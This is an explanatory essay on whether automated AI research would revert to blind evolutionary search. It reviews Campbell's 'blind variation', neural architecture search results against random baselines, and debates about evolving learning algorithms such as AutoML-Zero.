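# Would automated AI research be a return to blind search?

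## What would a return to blind search mean?

In automated AI research, AI systems do research on AI itself. A program proposes a change to a neural network, a training method or a piece of code, a computer tests it, and the program uses the result to choose what to try next. Many of these systems are modeled on biological evolution. They make variants of a design, score each one, and build the next round from the highest-scoring ones.

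If research passes to programs that generate variants and keep what scores well, one worry is that design might slide back from engineering to something more like natural selection. People would then understand less of what they were building, just as progress sped up. Natural selection produced the human brain although nothing in the process understood how brains work. Engineers also use a good deal of trial and error, but they combine it with theory. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how engineers try to work out the principles, use whatever tools exist, and test hypotheses as they go. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not design their aircraft by producing generations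 of variants and selecting the ones that flew.

How seriously to take this depends on the word "blind", which has confused people for more than sixty years.

### Campbell's phrase

The phrase goes back to the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who published a paper in 1960 on "blind variation and selective retention" in creative thought. Campbell held that people arrive at new knowledge by producing variations without knowing which will succeed, then keeping the ones that do. He never strictly defined "blind" and offered only what he called connotations of the word. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes two of them. Variations must be independent of the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial. *La epistemología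 evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell* (Lamas and Dressino, 2000) quotes another, that a later trial does not correct an earlier one or use the direction of its error.

Blind search does not have to be random. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) concedes that his own earlier work equated blind variations with random ones, that Campbell never did so, and that distortions of this kind drew most of the criticism. Citing Campbell, he lists systematic search, such as scanning a grid point by point, among the procedures that can produce blind variations. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, adds that a complex system can follow fixed rules exactly and still be blind if nobody can tell where it will settle without tracing every step.

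Simonton's repair is to measure blindness by *v*, which is how much the proposer knows beforehand about a variation's usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula has *v* = 1 and needs no trial. At *v* = 0 the proposer knows nothing and has to test the variation. When James Watson shuffled molecular models to find how the four DNA bases pair up, he had four arrangements to try and knew that one of them had to work, so *v* was about a quarter for each. The idea that blindness comes in degrees is the part worth keeping. Simonton also argues that highly creative ideas must be largely blind, but his formula for creativity multiplies originality, usefulness and surprise, and defines surprise as 1 − *v*. His conclusion is therefore close to true by definition, and he admits that it can look like a tautology.

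Gabora (2013) thinks the whole model is wrong for human creativity. In her example, each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed with one another as members of a generation do. This objection is weaker against a program that puts every candidate through the same test.

Blind search means trying variations without knowing which will work, and keeping those that score well. A *proposal* is a candidate design, program or experiment to be tested, and the *evaluator* is the automatic test that scores each proposal. The *search space* is the set of all designs a search can propose. It can be very narrow. For example, a program that can only vary the number of layers in a network will never propose a new kind of layer, however long it runs.

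Asking whether automated AI research would return to blind search is meaningful only if the question is about how much guidance a particular proposer already has at a particular moment. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) argues that any guidance a process has beforehand is either luck or the product of earlier selection. Heylighen agrees, saying that people rarely try things at random but that their expectations came from past trial and error. If this means that all research is ultimately blind search, as one reading of Campbell suggests, then research could not return to blind search because it has always been blind search.

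Campbell discussed Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, an early AI program that looked for proofs in logic, in much these terms. The program kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one it had to prove and discarded steps that made it less similar. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's comments and, against a rival interpretation, takes them to mean that the similarity rule is not blind, because it uses something already learned to shrink the search space. Only the search within the remaining space is blind. That seems the better reading, and it fits Campbell's remark that the rule makes the program miss roundabout proofs whose first step leads away from the goal. In their preface to a memorial issue of *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), Werner Callebaut and Rupert Riedl wrote that misunderstandings over "blindness" had kept AI researchers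 from noticing how well Campbell's ideas and Simon's went together.

### A row of 100 switches

A toy problem shows how far blind and random search can differ. A row of 100 switches has one correct setting, which nobody knows, and an evaluator reports how many switches are right. There are 2^100 possible settings, about 1.3 × 10^30, so someone who guesses whole settings at random will need that many tries on average.

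Now suppose a search starts from a random setting and flips one randomly chosen switch at a time, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. In *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, Doerr and Doerr (2013) showed that this takes very nearly *n* · H(*n*/2) − 1/2 flips for *n* switches, where H(*m*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For 100 switches, that is about 449 flips.

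The formula comes from adding up the average waits between improvements. About 50 switches start out wrong. While *k* of them are still wrong, a random flip hits one of those with probability *k*/100, so the next improvement takes 100/*k* flips on average. Adding these waits from *k* = 50 down to *k* = 1 gives roughly 450 flips. Most of them come at the end, with the last ten wrong switches taking about 293 flips, including 100 for the very last.

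Each of those flips is blind, because the choice of switch doesn't depend on whether the switch is wrong. The drop from 10^30 to 450 comes entirely from keeping partial successes. It doesn't require random flips. A person who walks along the row, flips each switch once and keeps the flips that help will finish in at most 100 flips. Only the starting position is random, and the person knows no more about any switch than someone flipping at random. Someone who knows which switches are wrong needs only one proposal.

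A search can be partly blind. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), the number of tests needed for this kind of problem grows only as *n*/log *n* with the best possible method, but as *n* log *n* or worse with most classic evolutionary algorithms. The faster method, which is highly artificial, tests settings that differ in many switches at once and uses the totals to infer which settings remain possible. It starts with no knowledge but uses the results of earlier trials, so it becomes less blind as it runs.

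All of this depends on partial credit. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 point when all 100 switches are right and 0 otherwise. Flipping one switch at a time no longer helps, because almost every flip leaves the score at 0, with no improvement to keep. Theorists call this the Needle problem. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) states that, without outside knowledge, no method does better than trying settings in random order without repeats. On average, that takes about 2^99 tests, half the possible settings, or some 20 trillion years at a billion tests a second. A person who knows which switches are wrong still needs only one proposal, because the bound applies only to methods that have nothing but the scores to go on. Those methods include every such evolutionary algorithm, so a cleverer one can't beat the bound, as *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints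 From Complexity Theory* points out.

Information can enter a search through the proposer, which can have it beforehand, or through the evaluator, which can supply it gradually. A search with neither is hopeless at any realistic scale. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives a business version of the Needle problem, a firm whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That single bit covers millions or billions of decisions, so nobody can tell which of them caused the bankruptcy.

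Branwen also compares how efficiently different methods use feedback in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. Evolutionary methods try whole models and look only at the final results. Methods that trace a result back to individual network parameters need three to ten times fewer trials, and the gap widens on harder problems. PILCO, which also learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can solve the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods can have trouble doing it in 10,000. But PILCO requires so much computation that it cannot handle problems much harder than this one. People still use blind methods, even though they waste trials, because each step takes little computation and needs no theory of the problem.

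### Drawing many and keeping the best

Some searches do not build on their successes. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N independent proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. The returns diminish quickly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.24 for 1,000, and 4.86 for 1,000,000. Increasing the number of draws a thousandfold, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, raises the expected best's distance above the mean by half.

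A random setting of the 100 switches has 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 1,000 random settings will have about 66 right, and the best of a million about 74. Flipping switches one at a time gets all 100 right after about 450 tests.

Improving the proposer helps more than drawing more ideas. If one proposer's ideas score 1.62 standard deviations higher on average than another's, with the same spread, then the best of 1,000 ideas from the better proposer should match the best of a million from the worse one.

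The conclusion depends heavily on the bell curve, though. Under an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the expected best of 1,000 draws is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean and the expected best of a million is 13.4, so the same thousandfold increase doubles the result. With a still heavier tail, where the chance of a score above *x* falls as 1/*x*², the increase multiplies the expected best by about 32. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, making many more attempts can therefore greatly improve the best result. Whether research ideas follow this pattern is an empirical question.

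### Three questions in one word

Many of these systems have two layers. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man program takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while a separate learning procedure adjusts the program so that it plays better. The learning procedure is the *outer search* for a design. The player is the *inner algorithm*, the design that the search finds and that then runs by itself. In the same way, evolution is an outer search, and the brain is the inner algorithm it found.

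People who fear a return to blind search usually have this picture of evolution and the brain in mind. It combines three separate questions: whether the proposals are informed, how much of the design the search supplies, and whether people can explain the result. The third question is about *legibility*, which is how far people can read a design, say why it works and predict when it will fail. In the brain's case, the mutations were uninformed, selection supplied the whole design, and neuroscientists are still trying to explain it.

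A search can be blind even when people do most of the design. An engineer who trains a network at twenty learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) and keeps the best is searching blindly, but the search supplies only one number. People wrote everything else and can read it. For that reason, Byrnes excludes this kind of automated tuning from the evolution analogy. He reserves the analogy for cases where the outer search does most of the design work, and he doubts that people will build AGI that way.

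Ordinary neural network training is nearly the reverse of blind search. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, then moves it that way. Its steps are informed in exactly the sense that Campbell's remark about correction rules out for a blind search. Yet training sets millions or billions of parameters, and people struggle to explain how the finished network works. A design can therefore be opaque even when the search that produced it was not blind.

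How much the search contributes also doesn't determine whether people can explain the outcome. On the row of switches, blind flipping supplies all 100 settings, yet it is easy to explain why the result scores best. In the opposite case, which Simonton mentions, a chemist tries a common catalyst on a new reaction without any sound knowledge of why it should work, and it does. The trial supplied only one choice, but nobody can explain why it worked.

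The answers matter for *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Informed proposals would let research advance with fewer experiments, and therefore faster wherever experiments are the bottleneck. If the results were illegible, people would be less able to check them in the time they had. People have long disagreed about whether evolution offers any guide to how sudden takeoff would be.

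## Did neural architecture search do better than chance?

Neural architecture search is the automated choice of a neural network's layers and connections. It is part of *AutoML*, the automation of machine learning choices that people used to make by hand, such as a network's architecture and training settings. The idea goes back to at least the late 1980s, and the field later grew to more than 1,000 papers in two years (White, Safari and colleagues, *Neural Architecture Search*, 2023). To test how much a search method contributes, researchers can compare its designs with designs drawn at random from the same search space. Two groups did this in 2019 and found that many of the published methods did little or no better than chance.

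### The three parts

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual breakdown of the method into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. People define the search space. The strategy picks a design from it, and the performance estimate, which is the evaluator here, returns a score that the strategy uses to choose the next design. The aim is to find the design with the lowest error on held-out data once training has found its best weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The search therefore has to run a second optimization, training, for each design it scores, so evaluation takes a lot of compute. Scoring 10,000 designs means training 10,000 networks in full, unless the search takes a shortcut such as stopping each training run early.

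In the most popular search spaces, people fix the network's outer skeleton and the search designs only a small module, called a cell, which the skeleton repeats many times. Such a space can still be enormous. White and colleagues give 10^35 designs for the NASNet space and 10^18 for the DARTS space, two standard ones for image recognition. But people usually modeled these spaces on the best hand-made networks of the day. White and colleagues describe the choice of search space as a trade-off. A small space with many hand-picked decisions is easy to search, while a large one made of primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves room for something new.

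### A controller that learns from scores

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) described each network as a string of choices. For each layer, the string gives the height, width and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) and which earlier layers feed into it. A much smaller network, called the controller, produces the string one choice at a time.

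A computer then builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The reward *R* is the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. For each choice in the string, the controller's parameters move in the direction (*R* − *b*) · ∇ log *P*(choice | earlier choices), where *b* is a running average of past results. This makes the choices in a string more likely if *R* is above *b* and less likely if it is below.

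The controller starts with small random weights, so its early proposals are close to blind. They become better informed as scores come in, but the controller learns only which choices have tended to score well.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). They don't say how long this took, but a later survey, *AutoML* (2019), puts it at 28 days. The plainest version of the search produced a 15-layer network with 5.50% error. After people added two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions they chose, the search reached 4.47%. The 3.65% that made the paper famous came after people added 40 filters to every layer of this last design, which raised its size from 7.1 million to 37.4 million parameters. The best comparable hand-made network had 3.74% error, and a variant using a trick that Zoph and Le left out had 3.46%. The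 search found a good wiring pattern, but it needed human help to match networks designed by experts.

"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" also compared its controller with random search. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of text for testing language models, the controller could evaluate at most 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible designs. Its best design beat the best from random search, and its top designs also did better on average.

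### A population that loses its oldest members

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution without a controller. The search starts by training and scoring 100 random designs from the NASNet space. At each step, it draws 25 designs at random from the population, copies the most accurate, and usually makes one random change to the copy, either rerouting a connection or swapping one operation for another. It then trains and scores the copy, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest member, regardless of accuracy.

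Removing the oldest designs instead of the worst may help because training is noisy, and a mediocre design sometimes gets a lucky score. If the search removed the worst designs, a lucky one could stay for the whole run and fill the population with its descendants. With aging, a design lasts only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained from scratch. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and aging did help in an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise.

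Each run trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, had 3.2 million parameters and an error rate of 3.34% on CIFAR-10. The best design that reinforcement learning had found in the same search space was about the same size and had an error rate of 3.41%. When enlarged to 469 million parameters, AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. People chose how many cells to stack and how wide to make them.

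Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each under identical conditions. Random search came last. Evolution was faster early on, but it and reinforcement learning reached similar final accuracy. Mutating blindly and keeping the best results therefore worked as well as using a proposer that learned from its results. Most of the gain on the row of 100 switches also came from keeping partial successes.

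The results were also interpretable. The evolved designs tended to have more connections running into a cell's output than random designs did, by about three standard deviations. Real and colleagues then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rose with the number.

### One network shared by every candidate

Few groups could afford 450 GPUs for a week. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier searches trained each candidate to completion, recorded its score and threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, shares weights among candidates. It trains one large network that contains every operation and connection in the search space, and each candidate is part of that network.

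The search alternates between training the weights and training the controller. To train the weights, it samples a candidate for each small batch of training images and updates only the weights on that candidate's path. To train the controller, it holds the weights fixed and uses candidates' scores on small batches of held-out images. At the end it samples several candidates, keeps the best, and trains that one from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, over a thousand times less computing than before, and found a network with 2.89% error.

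However, the scores now measure how well a candidate does with shared weights, which are a compromise among all the candidates that use them. Researchers check such scores with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings by taking the fraction of pairs that are in the same order in both and subtracting the fraction that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

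The rankings were unreliable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 candidates, trained the shared network for another tenth of a pass through the data, and ranked them again. τ between the two rankings was 0.547, so about 23% of all pairs had swapped places. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) tracked one run in which agreement with the true ranking swung between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten passes. DARTS, a popular method that blends all the options and uses gradient descent to decide how much weight each gets, did worse. *SGAS* (2019) compared DARTS's rankings during the search with the final ones and found τ of 0.16 for one version and −0.29 for the other, so the second version put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one.

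Other estimates that take little compute can work much better. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) looked for networks that label every pixel of an image. Designs' scores during the search predicted quite well how they would rank after longer training. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement) was 0.90 for 20 random designs and 0.73 for 20 from a trained controller. The controller's designs also scored reliably higher than the random ones.

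### Giving chance a fair budget

Papers on new search methods usually included a random baseline, but a weak one. Li and Talwalkar (2019) report in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that the ENAS paper compared its method with a single random network, and the DARTS paper used 8 for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly the same computing budget as DARTS and the same shortcuts as the specialized methods.

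One version of random search used early stopping. It trained every random design for one pass through the data, trained the top quarter for four times as long, and repeated this up to a limit of 300 passes. This let it try over 700 designs for images and over 300 for text. The other version trained a shared network as ENAS does, but on random candidates and with no controller. It then scored thousands of random designs with the shared weights and trained the most promising from scratch. Both versions proposed designs blindly, and their only advantage over plain random search was that they used less compute to evaluate each design.

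| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as quoted by Li and Talwalkar | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

(Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better in both columns.)

DARTS did slightly better on images, and random search with weight sharing did better on text. The margins are too small to rank the methods with confidence. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search on text with different random seeds, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs of the image version averaged 2.92% error. They also found that none of the 12 papers that had introduced search methods at leading conferences since 2018 provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

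Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared each search method with the average random design, which is easier to beat than the best of many. For each of eight methods on each of five image datasets, they drew eight random designs from the method's own search space, ran the search eight times, and trained all the resulting networks in the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. The searched designs' averages ranged from 3.4% below the random average to 2.9% above it, and only P-DARTS beat the random average on all five datasets.

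### Why there was so little left to find

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With so little spread, no search strategy could do much better than picking a design at random. If the scores followed a bell curve, the expected best of a million random designs would be only about 1.1 points above the average.

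Changes in the training recipe, such as training longer or altering the images, moved accuracy by more than three points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. When Yang and colleagues deliberately made the search space worse by using cruder operations, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the performance came from the skeleton and the training recipe, which people had designed.

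This also explains part of the trouble with rankings. When Yang and colleagues fully trained the same 32 designs twice, changing only the random seed, τ between the two rankings was 0.48. The designs performed so similarly that the seed often decided their order. Weight sharing can't have been the cause, because each design had its own weights. Weight sharing adds further error, but even a perfect ranking of those designs would have been of little use.

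### Larger spaces

An obvious objection to these tests was that they used small problems and restricted search spaces. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) raised it in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* and ran a search on ImageNet for networks that must run within a fixed time on a phone. Their method, TuNAS, combines weight sharing with a controller that learns from scores. They tried it in three search spaces of increasing size and compared it with random designs of the same speed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

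| Designs in the space | Average random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| 10^28 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| 10^43 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

TuNAS's lead over the best of 250 random designs grows from 0.7 points in the first search space to 1.7 in the second. The best of 20 is probably a fairer comparison, since Bender and colleagues estimate that one TuNAS search takes as much compute as trying 15 to 30 random designs. Against the best of 20, the lead grows from 0.9 to 2.5 points. The second space is larger because the search must also choose how many filters each layer has, which people had set in the first. Random designs do worse without those human choices, while TuNAS does almost as well as before.

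Learned search can clearly beat chance when people leave it design choices to make. Here it mostly replaced human work, since it ended within 0.2 points of known designs.

The table also gives evidence about how the scores of research ideas are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, the best of 250 draws should be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. In all three spaces it is less than 2 above, so the upper tail is thinner than a bell curve's. Making a huge number of attempts helps most when that tail is thick. The thin tail may be specific to architectures assembled from standard parts, but it suggests that sampling more of them is a poor way to make progress.

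### What people kept

Architecture search had its clearest practical success in vision networks for phones. These networks must balance accuracy against speed on a particular chip, and that balance is easy to measure but tedious to tune by hand. A search that trained thousands of candidates from scratch produced MnasNet, and researchers then used its filter sizes as the fixed values in the smallest of the three spaces above. The later search therefore started with knowledge from an earlier one, much as Bickhard and Campbell say guidance in general comes from earlier searches.

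Neural architecture search has had less influence on language models. The Evolved Transformer (2019), by David So and colleagues at Google, came from an evolutionary search that started from the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. White and colleagues cite it among the searched designs that beat hand-made ones, but it didn't displace the ordinary Transformer. Parts of Primer, a 2021 follow-up, lasted better. Its two main changes were to square the output of a standard activation function and to add a small convolution inside the attention layers. People can understand these changes and add them to an existing model by hand, and Nvidia used the squared activation in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024.

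The LSTM, a hand-made recurrent design from 1997, later overtook the recurrent cells that Zoph and Le found for text, which were supposed to improve on it. Zoph and Le's best network had a perplexity of 62.4 (lower is better), then a record. By 2019, according to figures collected by Li and Talwalkar, an LSTM had reached 57.3 with better training and 56.3 with automated tuning of its settings, without any search for a new architecture.

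The field also rarely searched truly open spaces. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system that assembles whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations, came closest to doing so, but it needed a very large amount of computing power.

### A language model builds the space

By 2025, researchers were using language models for part of the search. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a small language model proposes varied designs until one passes a threshold, and a larger model then refines the best. The designs still use parts from a predefined list. In other work, language models often write the changes to a network's code during an evolutionary search. These searches are also worth comparing with random draws.

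Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, divided the work differently so that they could measure each part. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model first proposes complete networks and uses their scores to propose new ones, for up to 160 trials. The language model then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which creates a search space of about 10^18 combinations without a person designing it. Finally, AgentNAS searches that space with the aging evolution of Real and colleagues for up to 160 more trials.

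On 17 tasks, from recognizing images to predicting the results of chess games, AgentNAS beat all published baselines on 11, and its seeds alone did so on 10. Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten random-number seeds each, and the evolutionary step significantly improved results on three. The largest of these gains was on a task involving images projected onto a sphere, where mean error fell from 47.4% to 45.2%. On the other three tasks, the mean result after evolution was slightly worse than the seed's.

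Inside the space the language model built, evolution and random search won three tasks each. The difference between this space and a more open one was far larger. On a task called CIFARTile, random search had 11.3% error after 160 trials in the language model's space, against 69.1% after 1,000 trials in einspace, a space that builds networks from basic operations using grammatical rules. Some of that gap comes from training recipes, which the language model also chose. But when Jeong and colleagues retrained their final designs with einspace's recipe, the designs still beat einspace's best on four of six tasks, so the architecture itself mattered a good deal here, unlike in 2019.

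This largely repeated the pattern of 2019, except that a language model replaced the human experts. Most of the useful knowledge went into the search space, and blind search made modest improvements within it. The networks were small and each was trained on a single older GPU, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

The search step could still help. On several tasks, once the language model's proposals had stopped improving, spending the remaining trials on evolution worked better than asking the model for more designs. The benefit depended on what the slots contained. For a task on fluid flow, one language model filled the slots for the most important layers with variants of the same operation, and evolution found nothing better than the seed. Another model had included a simpler operation, which evolution selected, improving the network.

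## Can a search invent a learning algorithm that people cannot read?

Architecture search chooses a network and leaves the learning to gradient descent, which people invented and can explain. A search could also look for the learning algorithm itself. That is much closer to what evolution did, since natural selection produced a brain that learns. In 2021 Byrnes argued that AI was unlikely to develop this way, and at the time no such search had led to state-of-the-art results. One has since done so, at least on video games.

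### The outer search as lead designer

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* defines the evolution analogy by three features. An outer search runs over an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design, and the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself. Such an algorithm can keep learning with the outer search switched off, just as a person can think about a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes finds it plausible that AGI will involve two of these features, but not all three.

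Most of the argument is about who designs the learning algorithm. Byrnes describes a search whose makers don't understand the system it produces. In his example, the system runs reinforcement learning and looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, but its makers don't know that it does either. He prefers a different biological comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the code for a learning algorithm, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code.

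Byrnes thinks automated design works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers are a good fit because they can label thousands of pictures a second and have to capture a great many details about the shapes and colors of things. Learning algorithms are a poor fit because a training run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind it are few and general, such as following a gradient or expecting to see again what one has seen before.

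Long trials also limit how much information an outer search can produce. If each candidate must learn about the world from scratch before anyone can score it, Byrnes expects a trial to last at least weeks or months, and perhaps over a year. A search that completes a few dozen trials yields only dozens of bits of information. Programmers would go back to ordinary engineering rather than wait for it.

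Finally, Byrnes expects the black box to be many orders of magnitude slower than code written by someone who knew what the inner algorithm did. A neural network of a given type executes nearly the same processor instructions whatever its weights are, and most of those instructions multiply matrices. If the inner algorithm needs to sort a list, training has to build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip has fast instructions for comparing numbers. A programmer who knew that the algorithm sorted lists would just call a sorting routine.

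One commenter on the post doubted that, arguing that people can choose an architecture that suits their hardware, and training will then use whatever that architecture does efficiently. The commenter guessed that the overhead would be far below tenfold for almost any algorithm anyone cares about. Neither side had measurements. The overhead also matters less now that language models can write and run ordinary code. For example, a model that needs to sort a long list can call a sorting routine.

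### An argument over 104 bits

Gwern Branwen objected more harshly in the comments, calling the post a straw man that ignored the research on evolving learning algorithms. He asked why one recent paper didn't count as an example of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference learning, a central idea in reinforcement learning.

In that paper, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Their reference point was DQN, a standard method that learns a value Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Its loss is δ², where

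δ = Q(*s*, *a*) − (*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)).

Here *r* is the reward that followed, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next actions *a*′, and γ discounts future rewards. Temporal-difference learning means correcting an estimate toward a later estimate in this way.

The search represented each loss as a graph of up to 20 operations. It used the same aging evolution that produced AmoebaNet, with a population of 300 and tournaments of 25, and each mutation replaced one operation with a random one. A candidate had to do reasonably well at balancing a pole on a cart before it got a full test. The search evaluated some 20,000 programs in about 72 hours on 300 processors. It arrived at temporal-difference learning from random graphs, and when it started from DQN it found improvements, including one named DQNReg with the loss 0.1 · Q(*s*, *a*) + δ². The extra term pushes down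 the Q values, which DQN tends to set too high, so Co-Reyes and colleagues could explain why the change helps.

Byrnes replied that anyone who wanted to run the best algorithm from this paper would first have to write, he guessed, many thousands of lines of code, all based on what people know about reinforcement learning. Then they would add the loss function, which he estimated holds at most 104 bits. That allows about 2 × 10^31 possible formulas, only 16 times as many as the row of 100 switches has settings. He also pointed out that Co-Reyes and colleagues had deliberately made their search language broad enough to express existing algorithms, so it was no surprise that temporal-difference learning was among the options.

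He seems right about this paper. He also said that AGI might be just a few such searches away, although he doubted it.

Other commenters raised the harder case of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Gradient descent produced that ability without anyone designing it, so a search had arguably already found a learning algorithm that people could not read. Byrnes granted that GPT-3 learns in some sense, but he didn't think it was the right kind of learning for AGI, because the model cannot keep expanding its knowledge past a limited input without more training. So part of the dispute is over what counts as a learning algorithm. His distinction has since become less sharp, because GPT-3 took in about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and current models take in hundreds of thousands.

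### How much can selection supply?

Suppose a blind proposer produces a particular design with probability *p*, and a search draws N proposals and keeps the best. The search can return that design only if it is among the N, which has probability at most N*p*. Selection therefore makes the design at most N times as likely, a gain of at most log₂ N bits.

Picking the best of 16 candidates therefore supplies at most 4 bits. A thousand rounds, each starting from the last winner, supply at most 4,000 bits, about as much as 500 characters of plain text. If the same chain of blind changes would reach some design with probability 2^−5,000 without selection, selection can raise that probability to at most 2^−1,000. This limit holds however good the evaluator is, as long as the search uses it only to pick winners.

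A network with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion bits, four million times what 1,000 rounds of best-of-16 would supply. Many of those bits aren't useful, but gradient descent still differs in kind from best-of-16. A single step of gradient descent gives a separate direction for every weight, while a round of best-of-16 gives 4 bits however large the design is. Natural selection had far more rounds. Byrnes puts the human genome at less than a gigabyte, and filling a gigabyte at 4 bits a round would take two billion rounds, which nobody can run when each candidate takes weeks to train.

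Co-Reyes and colleagues' result was short and readable mainly because people had capped the graph at 20 operations. The bound shows that selection did not keep it small. A tournament of 25 can supply 4.6 bits, so 20,000 tournaments could in principle supply about 93,000 bits, far more than 104.

This calculation assumes that the proposals contain no prior knowledge. That isn't true of language models, which can propose a thousand-line program whose content comes almost entirely from their training text. The calculation also assumes that the only information the search receives is which candidate won. If the search can compute how to change every part of a design at once, as gradient descent does, the bound doesn't apply.

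### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave the search much less to start from. It represented a learning algorithm as a program with three functions, one to set up the memory, one to predict and one to learn from the correct answer. The search could use 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, with no derivatives or ready-made network layers. In the main experiments, all three functions started empty. Mutations inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of an instruction's arguments, or randomized a whole function.

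Good programs are rare in this space. Random search found only one acceptable program in 10 million, even when the task was to fit a linear relationship, the program's length was fixed in advance, and only the necessary operations were allowed. Evolution was five times more efficient on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. On nonlinear data, random search found no acceptable program. It had done better in architecture search because people had filled that space with good designs.

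Real and colleagues again restricted the operations, this time to those that two-layer neural networks use, and evolution rediscovered such a network along with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients layer by layer. For the main experiment, they lifted the restriction and ran 10,000 processes for five days. At the speeds they quote, that is roughly ten trillion programs.

The task was to tell apart two classes of small pictures. The best evolved program classified 84.06% correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, and it also did better than both on three other datasets. Both were weak baselines by 2020. The search space could not express convolutions, which good image networks had relied on for years.

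It took some effort to work out what the winning program did. Software first removed the instructions that had no effect. Real and colleagues then deleted pieces of code to see whether accuracy fell. In later experiments, they looked for pieces that recurred across independent runs and inserted them into simpler programs. They compare this to biologists knocking out a gene to learn its function. The winning program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and summed its weights during training. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

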